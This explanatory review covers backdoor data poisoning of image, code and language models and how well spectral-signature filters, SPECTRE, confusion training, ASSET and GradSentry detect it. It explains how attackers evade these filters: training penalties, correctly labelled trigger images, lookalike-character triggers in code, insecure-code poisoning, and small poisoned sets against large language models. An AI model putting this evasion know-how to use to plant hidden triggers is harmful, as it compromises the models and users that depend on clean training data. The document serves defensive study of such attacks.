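SPECTRE's results depend on how many directions it keeps. Against 500 interpolated images, it needed to keep no more than about 55, and at 60 it could fail completely. The plain spectral filter, which SPECTRE was meant to improve on, removed all 500, so a badly tuned SPECTRE would have done worse. SPECTRE's automatic procedure chose a suitable number in this case.

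Qi and colleagues' silhouette scores also suggest that the label-consistent poison is well separated. A silhouette score compares how close each image is to its own group, poisoned or clean, with how close it is to the other group. Qi and colleagues computed the scores knowing which images were poisoned, so the scores measure how separate the groups were, not how well a defender could find them. The label-consistent attack scored 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the mislabelled BadNets patch and 0.39 for ISSBA. Blend and TaCT, which also use wrong labels, scored only 0.26 and 0.29.

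### The label-consistent attack in the four-filter comparison

Qi and colleagues also included the MIT attack in their comparison of the four filters. With 150 poisoned images and no defence, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time.

| Filter | Poison removed | Clean images removed | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral filter | 94.4% | 4.2% | 40.8% |
| Activation clustering | 33.3% | 1.0% | 62.2% |
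| SCAn | 66.7% | 4.0% | 32.9% |
| SPECTRE | 100.0% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

The spectral filter removed nearly all the poison, but the attack still succeeded 40.8% of the time on average. About eight of the 150 poisoned images survived in a typical run, or 25 across all three runs. A single run with a 100% success rate would raise the three-run average to only 33.3%, so at least two of the three networks must have kept some of the backdoor.

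It is surprising that so few images were enough, because 31 perturbed images gave only 5.1% success in the tests by Hayase and colleagues. The two groups used different networks, which may account for some of the difference, but the published averages don't explain it.

As with TaCT, the figures for activation clustering and SCAn look like averages over runs where the defense either worked completely or failed completely. For activation clustering, one working run and two failed runs would average 33.3% removal and about 63% attack success, compared with the reported 62.2%. For SCAn, two working runs and one failed run would average 66.7% removal and about 32% attack success, compared with the reported 32.9%.

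The cutoffs these filters use could produce such results. In this comparison, activation clustering removes a group only if it contains less than 35% of the class, and SCAn acts on a class only if its score passes a threshold. A small difference between two training runs can therefore determine whether a filter removes all of the poison or none of it. The table gives only averages, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

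When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned images to 300, all four filters removed every one. More poison was also easier to find in the earlier tests. The point at which the spectral filter starts to work varies, since it removed most of the poison at 150 poisoned images in one set of tests and almost none at 125 in the other. Qi and colleagues used representations with 64 numbers, while Hayase and colleagues used representations with 4,096.

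Given these numbers, an attacker would have difficulty getting past both a person and the original filter. The faint triggers in the MIT experiments failed with 75 images and worked with 300, but at 250 or 300 the spectral filter removed every perturbed image in both sets of tests. Hayase and colleagues used black-and-white patches, though, and a faint trigger might leave a weaker signature, so their results may not apply to it.

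### Later attacks with correct labels

The original filter's success against an attack depends mainly on the number of poisoned images and their distance from the clean ones, and later label-consistent attacks differ from the MIT attack in both. The label affects detection only indirectly, through the features the network learns.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2020), by Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, presents an attack that depends on where the poisoned images lie in the representation. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, describe it as matching the representations of target-class images to those of images from another class that carry the trigger. The poisoned images then need no visible trigger for the network to rely on during training, so the argument from reliance on the trigger is hard to apply. Hayase and colleagues did not test SPECTRE on this attack, but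 they named the attack as an example when they called for research into how well different kinds of defence work against different attacks.

*Checkerboard* presents an attack that needs very few poisoned images. The attacker adds a faint fixed pattern to pictures that already belong to the target class. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues poisoned 20 images, which is 0.4% of one class or 0.04% of the training set, and the attack succeeded 95.7% of the time. With a single poisoned image, it succeeded 74.4% of the time. Under the same limits on the number of images and the size of the change, the MIT attack succeeded 0.6% of the time. This was a harsh test, since Turner and colleagues had also found that their method helped little with only 20 images.

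Using so few images should help the attacker against the original spectral filter. At the same distance from the clean images, 20 poisoned images add about one twelfth as much variance as a group making up 5% of the class, so they would have to be about 3.5 times as far away to add the same amount. The lemma of Tran and colleagues requires a gap of about 39 standard deviations for 20 images, compared with 11 at a 5% poison rate, although the filter has worked with smaller gaps.

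SPECTRE's performance is harder to predict. In tests by Hayase and colleagues, the smallest attack it caught used 31 perturbed images, and it found all of them. It found none of the 15 in a smaller attack, but that attack had not worked, so the network may never have learned a trigger for SPECTRE to find. Twenty images that do plant a backdoor could be easier to detect.

On larger images, *Checkerboard* creates a different problem for the filter. Yang and colleagues used 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and poisoned 520 of the roughly 1,300 images in the target class. The poisoned images made up 40% of that class but only 0.4% of the training set, and the attack succeeded 83.8% of the time. A defender using the spectral filter with the correct bound would have to delete 780 images from every class, or about 60% of the dataset, although poisoning so much of one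 class could also add a lot of variance and make the attack easy to see.

Yang and colleagues report that they tried 19 defences of several kinds, and that none consistently removed the backdoor without making the model substantially less useful. This is a broader claim than saying the poison is invisible in the learned representations, because a filter could find every poisoned image in the large attack and still delete too many clean ones to be worth using.

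## How did later attacks defeat filters that look for separation?

All four filters in the earlier comparison depend on what Qi and colleagues call the *latent separability assumption*. This is the assumption that a backdoored network represents the poisoned and clean images of the target class as two separate groups, and the images of each other class as one group. Qi and colleagues found this separation in the six existing attacks they tested, but nobody had shown that every backdoor attack must produce it.

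Attackers have since found two main ways to avoid the separation these filters look for. Some train the network themselves, so they can shape its representations directly. Others only supply data, but choose it so that the trigger no longer reliably predicts the label.

### Attackers who control training

An attacker who trains the network can add a term to the training objective that penalizes any difference between the representations of poisoned and clean images. This attack is outside the threat model of the 2018 spectral signatures paper, in which the victim trains the network.

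*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) tested the penalty on CIFAR-10. The spectral filter reduced an ordinary attack's success rate to 1.5%, but an attack with the penalty still succeeded 97.3% of the time after filtering. For activation clustering, the figures were 1.9% and 96.2%. At least five later attacks also build the penalty into training.

Tan and Shokri's poisoned images were ordinary mislabelled pictures with a visible trigger, so a defender who trained a new network on the same data would probably see the spectral signature return. The result matters most to someone who receives a finished network and checks it using its own activations.

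### Making the trigger an unreliable guide

Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who only supplies data could also prevent separation. They started from the two explanations for separation given earlier, that the trigger's signal overwhelms everything else in the picture and that the network learns a separate shortcut rule for images that carry the trigger.

Both explanations depend on the trigger reliably predicting the label. Qi and colleagues made it unreliable by putting the trigger on some training images from all classes and keeping their correct labels. They call these images *regularisation samples*. A network that let the trigger outweigh everything else, or that followed the shortcut rule, would misclassify them.

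In the simplified example with cats and dogs, a clear cat scores −4 and the trigger adds a weight w. A cat with the trigger that is labelled "dog" must score at least +1, so w has to be at least 5. If another cat with the trigger keeps the label "cat" and must score at most −1, w can be at most 3. No single weight satisfies both conditions, so the network has to use other details of the two pictures to tell them apart. Qi and colleagues expected the resulting representations to mix the trigger and the ordinary features more evenly.

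TaCT also includes correctly labelled images with the trigger, but its data still fit a simple rule that the trigger changes the label only on images from one source class. Qi and colleagues choose at random which images to mislabel, so no such rule fits their data. The difference seems to matter, because SPECTRE removed every poisoned image from TaCT whether there were 50, 100 or 150.

The method has a drawback for the attacker, because a network that relies less on the trigger is also less likely to respond to it at test time. Qi and colleagues compensated by making the trigger weaker and more varied in the training images than in the attack itself.

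### How the four filters performed

Qi and colleagues built two attacks this way: Adaptive-Blend, a version of the Blend attack, and Adaptive-Patch, which uses small patches. They tested both on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images, as in the rest of the comparison. Each cell gives the share of the poison removed, followed by attack success after retraining.

| Filter | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
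|---|---|---|
| None | – / 76.5% | – / 97.5% |
| Spectral filter | 13.3% / 62.0% | 10.0% / 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0.0% / 76.0% | 0.0% / 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0.0% / 78.2% | 0.0% / 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 6.9% / 69.0% | 0.0% / 94.8% |

On average, the spectral filter removed 20 of the 150 poisoned images in one attack and 15 in the other. Deleting as many images at random as the filter did would have removed about seven poisoned ones. A weak signal therefore remained along the top direction, but it was not enough to stop either attack.

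Against Adaptive-Patch, SPECTRE removed no poisoned images in any of the three runs, although random deletions from the target class would have removed about seven each time. The simplest explanation is that SPECTRE chose the wrong class to filter. If so, the poison no longer made the target class look more unusual than a clean one.

The silhouette scores also fell. They were 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.09 for Adaptive-Patch, compared with at least 0.26 for the six existing attacks.

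Adaptive-Patch differs from the ordinary patch attack in both its triggers and its labels, so Qi and colleagues ran a control that kept the same triggers but left out the correctly labelled images. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison in that control. The researchers also added correctly labelled images to an attack borrowed from federated learning. SPECTRE's removal rate fell from 64.0% to 10.0%, and attack success after retraining rose from 2.4% to 62.5%. These comparisons are good evidence that the attacks evade SPECTRE mainly because the correctly labelled images make the trigger a less reliable sign of the target label.

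### What evasion costs the attacker

Qi and colleagues then varied the number of correctly labelled images in Adaptive-Blend, keeping the 150 mislabelled ones fixed.

| Correctly labelled images with the trigger | Success without a filter | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Fewest tested | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| More | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
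| Main experiment | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| One step further | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| Most tested | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

As the evasion became stronger, the share of poison that SPECTRE removed fell from 67.3% to zero, while the attack's success rate without a filter fell from 89.0% to 74.1%. Adding still more correctly labelled images did not help the attacker, because SPECTRE was already missing all the poison and the extra images weakened the backdoor further. In the last two rows, the attack's success rate was higher after filtering than before, even though SPECTRE had removed only clean images. Differences of a few percentage points in this table are probably due to chance variation between training runs.

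The changes to the trigger were also necessary. With correctly labelled images but the standard trigger, Adaptive-Blend succeeded only 52.1% of the time without a filter, and SPECTRE reduced this to 32.5%.

The attacker also has to choose the number of mislabelled images carefully. With 1,000, both attacks became much easier to detect. Qi and colleagues suggest that when so many images carry the pattern, the network learns a strong signal for it despite the correctly labelled ones. With too few, the backdoor weakens. Adaptive-Blend succeeded 58.2% of the time with 100 mislabelled images and 18.1% with 50, while Adaptive-Patch still succeeded 75.1% of the time with 50.

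Using fewer images helps *Checkerboard* against the original filter, but it would not have been enough on its own. When Qi and colleagues cut the ordinary Blend attack to 50 images, SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of them and reduced attack success to 8.7%.

### A difference that only the attacker can see

Even in the adaptive attacks, the network represented poisoned and clean images somewhat differently. Qi and colleagues measured this by fitting the straight boundary that best separated the two groups, using labels that marked which images were poisoned. Overfitting may explain part of the difference, because a boundary in 64 dimensions can partly separate almost any 150 points from the rest. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who only supplies data could remove the difference completely.

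A real difference of this kind can still be useless to a defender. Suppose a class has 5,000 clean images and 150 poisoned ones, and the defender has whitened the representations perfectly, so the clean images have a variance of 1 in all 64 directions. The average of the poisoned images is 1.5 units from the average of the clean ones. Anyone who knows which images are poisoned can easily detect that gap by comparing the two averages, because the average of 150 images has an error of only about 0.08 in any one direction.

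A defender without that knowledge has to look for extra variance. The gap adds only 0.029 × 0.971 × 1.5², or about 0.06, to the variance in its direction. With 5,150 normally distributed points in 64 dimensions, chance alone raises the largest variance in any direction to about 1.24, so the direction that separates the poison doesn't stand out. In this example, the gap would have to be about two units before the top direction revealed anything useful about the poison.

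### Other networks and datasets

The adaptive attacks evade the filters better on some network architectures than on others. Qi and colleagues used a small ResNet in their main tests. On VGG-16, the spectral filter removed 59.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poison and 53.3% of the Adaptive-Patch poison, while SPECTRE removed none of either. On MobileNet-V2, the spectral filter removed only 3.3% and 2.7%, slightly less than random deletion would have.

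The results also depend on the dataset. On GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, the spectral filter removed 43.0% of the Adaptive-Blend poison and 74.4% of the Adaptive-Patch poison, but it also deleted 17.9% and 25.4% of the clean images, respectively. SPECTRE again removed none of the poison. The contrast was clearest on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, where SPECTRE removed all the poison from two ordinary attacks and none from the adaptive versions.

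An overlapping group of researchers later got a very different result with a larger network. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested the same attacks on CIFAR-10 using ResNet18, which has 11.2 million adjustable weights, compared with 270,000 in the small ResNet. SPECTRE removed 90.2% of the Adaptive-Blend poison and 77.8% of the Adaptive-Patch poison. After retraining, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 3.9% of the time and Adaptive-Patch succeeded 1.1% of the time.

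Some of this improvement comes from deleting more images. SPECTRE removed 2.0% of the clean images in these tests, compared with 0.5% before. But deleting that many images at random from the target class alone would have caught only about a fifth of the poison. The representations also seem to have been better separated, judging from plots of the Adaptive-Blend images on the two networks.

This fits the view of the NeurIPS reviewer who linked the separation to networks having far more weights than they need. But the two networks differ in more than size, and the results on VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2 don't suggest a simple rule. Defenders do have an advantage because they can filter the data with a different network from the one they deploy. They can choose whichever design separates poison best, and an attacker who only supplies data may not know which one that is.

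### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues argue that the older filters share a basic weakness because the defender trains a network in the usual way, as the attacker expects, and then hopes the poisoned images will stand out. A defender who holds the data can instead train on it however they like, and the attacker can no longer respond.

They state this as a mathematical result: the best detection rate a defender can achieve by changing the training is at least as high as the best rate without changing it. This is true almost by definition, because the defender can still choose ordinary training, and it doesn't help the defender find a better option.

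They propose *confusion training*, which deliberately damages the network's ability to recognise ordinary images while leaving the backdoor intact. The defender needs a small set of images known to be clean. The procedure has four main steps.

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way, so that it learns any backdoor.
2. Continue training on the suspect data together with the clean images, but give the clean images random wrong labels. Change these labels at every step so that the network cannot memorise them.
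3. Discard the suspect images with the highest loss, which are mostly clean, and repeat the training on the rest.
4. Flag every image in the suspect dataset whose given label the network still predicts.

At each step of the second stage, the network reduces the combined loss

ℓ = [ ℓ_suspect + (λ − 1) ℓ_confusion ] / λ,

where ℓ_suspect is the loss on the suspect images with their given labels and ℓ_confusion is the loss on the clean images with wrong labels. The value of λ is large enough to give the wrong labels more weight. The network therefore stops associating wings and beaks with the label "bird". Since none of the clean images carries the trigger, nothing in the wrong labels contradicts the link between the trigger and the target class. A poisoned image still gets its given label, while most clean images do not.

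The following results are for ResNet18. Each cell again gives the share of the poison removed and attack success after retraining.

| Attack | Success without a filter | Spectral filter | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Blend, CIFAR-10 | 84.8% | 51.6% / 41.5% | 90.2% / 3.9% | 96.2% / 2.2% |
| Adaptive-Patch, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 1.1% / 99.8% | 77.8% / 1.1% | 96.0% / 1.4% |
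| Adaptive-Blend, GTSRB | 93.9% | 43.4% / 74.3% | 0.0% / 93.4% | 98.3% / 0.3% |
| Adaptive-Patch, GTSRB | 53.4% | 64.7% / 10.2% | 0.0% / 52.8% | 94.2% / 0.2% |

Confusion training was the only one of the three to stop both attacks on both datasets. It also removed all the poison from the MIT group's label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it deleted 2.2% of the images, compared with 15% for the spectral filter.

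Confusion training requires a set of clean images, and the main tests used 2,000. With only 250, it still caught most of the poison but sometimes deleted more than 20% of the clean data. Networks retrained on what was left still kept an accuracy above 91%. The choice of network mattered more, as confusion training was stable on ResNet18 and MobileNet-V2 but often failed on VGG-16 and DenseNet121. Qi and colleagues attribute these failures to those designs being harder to train.

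### ASSET

Confusion training works only if the network can unlearn what a bird looks like without unlearning the trigger. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) identify a label-consistent attack for which this fails. Its trigger is closely tied to the natural features of the target class, so wrong labels on clean images disrupt both. They also found that confusion training needed careful tuning and that its results varied considerably with the poison rate. This conflicts with the fairly steady results that Qi and colleagues report for poison rates from 0.1% to 10% of the training set.

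ASSET also uses a small clean set, B, to change how the network behaves on the suspect dataset, D. It trains a network to lower some loss L on the clean set and to raise the same loss on the suspect one. Giving the two aims equal weight, the network minimises

(average of L over B) − (average of L over D).

If the clean set resembles the clean part of the suspect data, most of this expression cancels. Writing ε for the poisoned share of the whole dataset, what remains is

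ε × (average loss on clean images − average loss on poisoned images).

The network can reduce this only by giving poisoned images a higher loss than clean ones, which is the separation the defender wants. The loss doesn't have to involve labels, so the method can also work on unlabelled data.

The formula may also explain why low poison rates are difficult. If 0.3% of the images are poisoned, the difference is multiplied by only 0.003. Pan and colleagues found that in such cases the second aim overwhelms the first, and clean and poisoned images both end up with high losses. They therefore added an inner round that selects the most suspicious images, then raised the loss only on those. If half of the selected images were poisoned, the factor would rise from 0.003 to 0.5.

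Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven other methods in 56 attack settings. They report that only ASSET worked reliably in all 56 and detected the label-consistent attack that defeats confusion training. These are the developers' own tests, and ASSET still needs a clean set and requires that no more than half of the data be poisoned.

Pan and colleagues' experiments also show that the older filters depend on the network learning from the suspect data from scratch. When a defender instead takes an already trained network and adjusts it on the suspect data, the poisoned images stand out less, and filters that use learned representations do much worse. Results were even worse for networks that learn from unlabelled images, where the existing methods that could be adapted detected less than 26% of the poison on average.

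### What recent attacks still leave visible

An attack can defeat a filter and still leave traces. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the trigger changes the image in ten attacks, how far the network separates triggered from clean images, and how strongly the backdoor is concentrated in particular parts of the network's weights. They tested four image datasets and used ResNet18 for the main comparison.

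The table gives each attack's average position relative to the other attacks on the same dataset, from 0 for the smallest trace to 1 for the largest. BppAttack changes the image in ways that are hard to see. Grond is a label-consistent attack designed to leave little trace in the weights.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Image | Representation | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
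| BppAttack | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive-Patch | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adaptive-Blend | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

No attack was the best hidden in the representations, the weights and the image all at once. Adaptive-Patch was the best hidden in the representations, as its designers intended, but it was about average in the weights and slightly worse than average in the image.

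The attack was also unreliable. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 92.2% of the time when 0.3% of the training set was poisoned, but only 30.1% of the time at 5%. At 0.3%, it succeeded less than 3% of the time on the three other datasets, so some of its small traces come from backdoors that barely worked. Weak backdoors do not explain its result on CIFAR-10 at 0.3%, where all 15 networks that Tajalli and colleagues trained had lower silhouette scores than any of 28 networks with other backdoors.

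The title suggests that attackers have to trade one kind of trace for another, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the measures give different results. Attacks that changed the image less tended to leave larger traces in the weights, with a rank correlation of −0.24. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.41 to 0.07, so there may be no relationship.

A more useful finding for defenders is that Adaptive-Blend made the poisoned training images harder to distinguish, but the network still represented the attacker's test images very differently from clean ones. On CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the training set poisoned, the silhouette score, which uses the poisoned training images, was 0.15 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.28 for ordinary Blend. A distance between distributions, which uses test images with the trigger added, was almost the same for both, at 2.10 for Adaptive-Blend and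 2.08 for Blend. This makes sense because the attacker uses a stronger trigger at test time.

A defender might therefore catch the attack when someone uses the backdoor, even after missing the poison in the training data. Qi and colleagues tested STRIP, which mixes other pictures into an incoming image and checks whether the network's answer stays unusually constant. At a setting that rejected 10% of clean inputs, STRIP caught 99.9% of Adaptive-Patch inputs but only 7.4% of Adaptive-Blend inputs. An attacker could also evade STRIP by using a weaker trigger, but the attack would succeed less often. In one set of tests, the share of Adaptive-Patch inputs caught fell from 99.0% to 5.3%, and attack success fell from 97.5% to 25.6%.

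The traces that Tajalli and colleagues measured are not detection methods. Nearly all of the measurements require the trigger or a list of the poisoned images, which a defender doesn't have. Only one, an estimate of how strongly each part of the network can influence later layers, can be computed from the weights alone. When the researchers retrained four of the attacks with different random seeds, that estimate typically varied by about 17%, and its ranking of the attacks changed from seed to seed.

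## Does the method work on code, language and medical models?

Spectral filtering can find poisoned training examples in source code and small medical images, but on code the results depend on settings that a defender has no reliable way to choose. There is very little direct evidence that it works on general-purpose language models, where an attacker may need to poison only a tiny share of the training data.

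### What changes outside image classification

The original filter examines one class at a time. A model that summarises a program or answers a question produces a sequence of words, so its training data has no short list of classes. The defender has to treat the whole dataset as one group, which makes the poisoned share smaller. If the classes in CIFAR-10 were pooled, with 250 poisoned images, the lemma would require the clean and poisoned averages to be about 35 standard deviations apart, up from 11. The pooled examples also vary more, so the standard deviation is probably larger.

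*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) adapted the filter to models that predict a function's name from its code. The triggers were pieces of dead code, which do not affect what a program does. A fixed trigger is the same snippet every time, while a grammatical trigger is generated at random from a set of rules. Deleting dead code automatically is not a complete defence, since a widely used compiler, for instance, cannot tell that sin(x) < −2 is always false.

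The first difficulty was choosing which representation of each program to check for outliers. These models have an encoder, which processes the program, and a decoder, which produces the output. On 10,000 programs, 5% of them poisoned, neither word counts nor the model's learned vectors for individual symbols separated the poisoned programs from the clean ones. The encoder's output separated them clearly in a model that takes code as plain text, but not in one that takes paths through the program's syntax tree. For that model, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used context vectors, which summarise the parts of the input that the decoder uses for each output word. Each program then has several vectors, and its outlier score is the highest of their scores.

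They also found that a single direction worked poorly on code, so they computed the outlier score from the top k directions. This helps if varied triggers spread the poison over several directions, or if ordinary differences between programs take up the first few. But those ordinary differences still count toward the score, and they can hide the poison. Suppose the score adds up squared distances along ten directions, and clean examples have a variance of 100 in nine of them. Clean scores then typically vary by more than 400, while a poisoned example six units out along the tenth gains only 36. SPECTRE's whitening step deals with this problem.

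### Which settings matter for code?

Later studies of code models commonly used ten directions and deleted 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker had poisoned. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested whether these settings worked well. The researchers trained models to summarise Python functions and poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set. Every poisoned function had the summary "This function is load from the disk safely." They used fixed triggers, grammatical triggers and a tailored trigger that varies with the program it is added to.

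They tested nine attacks with seven values of k from 1 to 50, two networks for computing the representations (CodeBERT and CodeT5), and two deletion rates (10% and 15% of the data), which made 252 combinations. Every attack succeeded 100% of the time without a filter. The table shows attack success after filtering and retraining.

| Trigger | Poisoned share of training set | Usual setting | Best setting found |
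|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| | 10% | 100.0% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | 5% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| | 10% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Tailored | 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | 5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The study rates the usual setting as suboptimal in six of the nine cases, but attack success differs in only five. Some of the improvement at 5% may also come from deleting more data, since the usual rule would delete only 7.5%.

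The number of directions, k, mattered most at the lowest poison rate. With 1% of the data poisoned, attacks succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when k was 3 or less, and 10.8% of the time when it was 10 or more. The study recommends a small k at higher poison rates, but the evidence for this is weak. At 5%, the averages were 75.9% for small k and 82.2% for large k, each with an uncertainty of more than ten percentage points. At 10%, both averages were about 90%.

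A defender who does not know the poison rate could therefore choose a large k without losing much. Choosing a network is harder because the best one depends on the trigger. CodeBERT did better against fixed and grammatical triggers, and CodeT5 did better against tailored ones. With the fixed trigger at a 10% poison rate, the lowest attack success rate was 42.1% using CodeBERT and 100% using CodeT5.

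The researchers suggest that a defender might recognise heavy poisoning from a BLEU score well above published results. BLEU measures how much a model's summaries overlap with a reference text. On test data poisoned at the same rate as the training data, the score rose from 17.7 for a clean model to about 26 at 10% poison, because the model had learned to reproduce the attacker's sentence. The check works only if the test data are poisoned too, and at 1% poison the scores were between 17.4 and 19.5, which would not look suspicious.

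The study also recommends judging a setting by the share of the remaining data that is clean, instead of by the removal rate. This measure tracked attack success more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.31. But a defender cannot calculate either measure without knowing which examples are poisoned. Cleaner data also did not always mean a less successful attack. At a 5% poison rate, the best setting left 0.17% poison in the data for the fixed trigger, and the attack succeeded 28.1% of the time. For the tailored trigger it left 0.33%, and the attack failed completely.

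The researchers then ran a small test on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a large language model for code. They poisoned 1% of the data and assumed the defender knew that rate. Raising k from 10 to 50 cut the attack's success rate from 25% to 12.5% for the tailored trigger and from 100% to 50% for the grammatical one, but left it at 100% for the fixed one.

These improvements are not convincing, because the clean share of the filtered data hardly changed. For the grammatical trigger, it was 99.9568% at both settings. All the success rates are also multiples of 12.5%, as they would be if the researchers had tested only eight examples. The clean shares imply that the filter removed about 96% of the grammatical poison at either setting, but the few examples it missed were enough to keep the backdoor working.

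Attackers can also adapt their triggers to code. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a backdoor to prove ownership of a model. The method splits the trigger into single characters and swaps each for a lookalike from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin one. The paper reports low detection rates under spectral filtering, but a defender could probably find these characters easily by searching for unexpected alphabets.

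### Poison without a trigger

In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested a poisoning attack that has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense. Each training example pairs a task description with Python code that performs the task. The attacker leaves the description unchanged and replaces the safe code with code that does the same job but contains a security flaw. The model then tends to write insecure code for similar requests.

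Improta poisoned between 0% and 20% of a training set of about 1,200 examples and applied the filter to three models. The filter flagged about 10% of the data in almost every test, including the one with no poison. Flagging that many examples at random would catch about 10% of the poison. The table shows the share the filter caught.

| Poisoned share of training set | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 |
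|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 28% | 8% |
| 10% | 5% | 21% | 8% |
| 15% | 5% | 25% | 6% |
| 20% | 2% | 25% | 12% |

Only CodeT5+ gave results clearly better than chance. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.19 to 0.34 as the amount of poison increased. Improta concludes that detection improved, but the rise is mostly due to the larger share of poisoned data. When more of the data is poisoned, more of the flagged examples will be poisoned even if the filter picks no better than before. The share of poisoned examples that the filter caught did not increase.

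The filter may have performed poorly because it used the encoder's output. In these models the encoder receives only the description, which the attacker had not changed, while the flaw was in the code that the decoder learns to generate. The better results on CodeT5+ may reflect the subjects of the targeted requests more than the poison itself. A filter based on the decoder might do better, but Improta did not test one.

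Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known security problems, worked better because it looked for the flaw directly. At a 5% poisoning rate, it caught 58% of the poisoned examples but also flagged 80 clean ones. At 20%, it caught 62% and flagged 38 clean ones.

### What 250 documents do to the arithmetic

Language models are trained on far larger datasets. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion adjustable weights, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, with the aim of making the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

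In these experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attacker needed.

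They did not test spectral filtering, or whether the backdoors planted in initial training survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant. They did find that further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. The figures below are calculated from the lemma of Tran and colleagues, which requires a gap of √(6/ε) standard deviations, and are not measurements.

| Training data | Poisoned share | Gap required by the lemma |
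|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 class, 250 images | 5% of the class | 11σ |
| 600-million-weight model, 250 documents | 0.0035% of the text | about 410σ |
| 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents | 0.00016% of the text | about 1,900σ |

The last two shares are fractions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. A filter would probably score whole documents instead. If clean documents are on average as long as the poisoned ones, the dataset for the largest model would contain about 155 million documents.

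The filter has worked on images with smaller gaps than the lemma requires, but here the poison also adds very little variance. If 250 poisoned documents were 100 standard deviations away from the rest, they would raise the variance in that direction by only 1.6%. Ordinary differences between languages or subjects could easily hide that increase.

Whitening could help in principle. The theorem on whitened representations in the 2022 federated-learning paper by Wang, Hayase and colleagues requires a gap that grows with √log(1/ε), so the gap would only about double between the first row and the last. But the theorem also requires on the order of d²/ε³ samples, which is more than 10²¹ documents even with 100 dimensions.

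Deleting too much data would be less of a problem than it was with images. The usual rule would remove only 375 documents, and a developer could do without a million. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because the original procedure trains the model twice. The developer could use a small model for the first run, since 250 documents also backdoored the smallest models in the study, but nobody has shown that a small model's representations would separate the poisoned documents from the clean ones.

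The filter is more promising for fine-tuning, where datasets are usually smaller. If an attacker added 250 examples to 100,000 clean ones, the lemma would require a gap of about 49 standard deviations. With 1,000 clean examples, the required gap would be only 5.5.

### Filters for language models

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of spectral signatures on a general-purpose language model in 2025 or 2026, although the literature is large and one could easily go unnoticed. The small Qwen experiment comes closest to such a test.

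Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, propose a related filter for fine-tuning data and test it on Llama-2-7B. For each example, they compute the gradient, which describes how the weights of the model's last layer would have to change to fit that example better. They take the 16 largest singular values of this matrix, divide each by their sum to get shares pⱼ, and calculate

H = −(1/log 16) Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ.

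H is close to 0 if one direction dominates the change and equals 1 if all 16 matter equally. Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example has a high H because the model has to learn both the normal task and the trigger from it. Having fewer poisoned examples weakens a spectral signature but not this score, because the method scores each example separately. It also works before fine-tuning begins, so the defender does not have to train on the poisoned data first.

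With 10% of the data poisoned, the filter reduced attack success to zero in all 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four attacks. On one dataset, it also removed roughly 9% of the clean examples. At that rate, it would flag about 14 million clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones in the 155-million-document example.

The comparison included CUBE, which looks for clusters in learned representations, but not spectral signatures. CUBE also reduced attack success to zero in every test. This suggests that the poisoned data was separate from the clean data in the representations, at least for these attacks. The attacks were fairly easy to detect, though, because every poisoned answer told the user to click on the same malicious link. A search for repeated text might have found them too.

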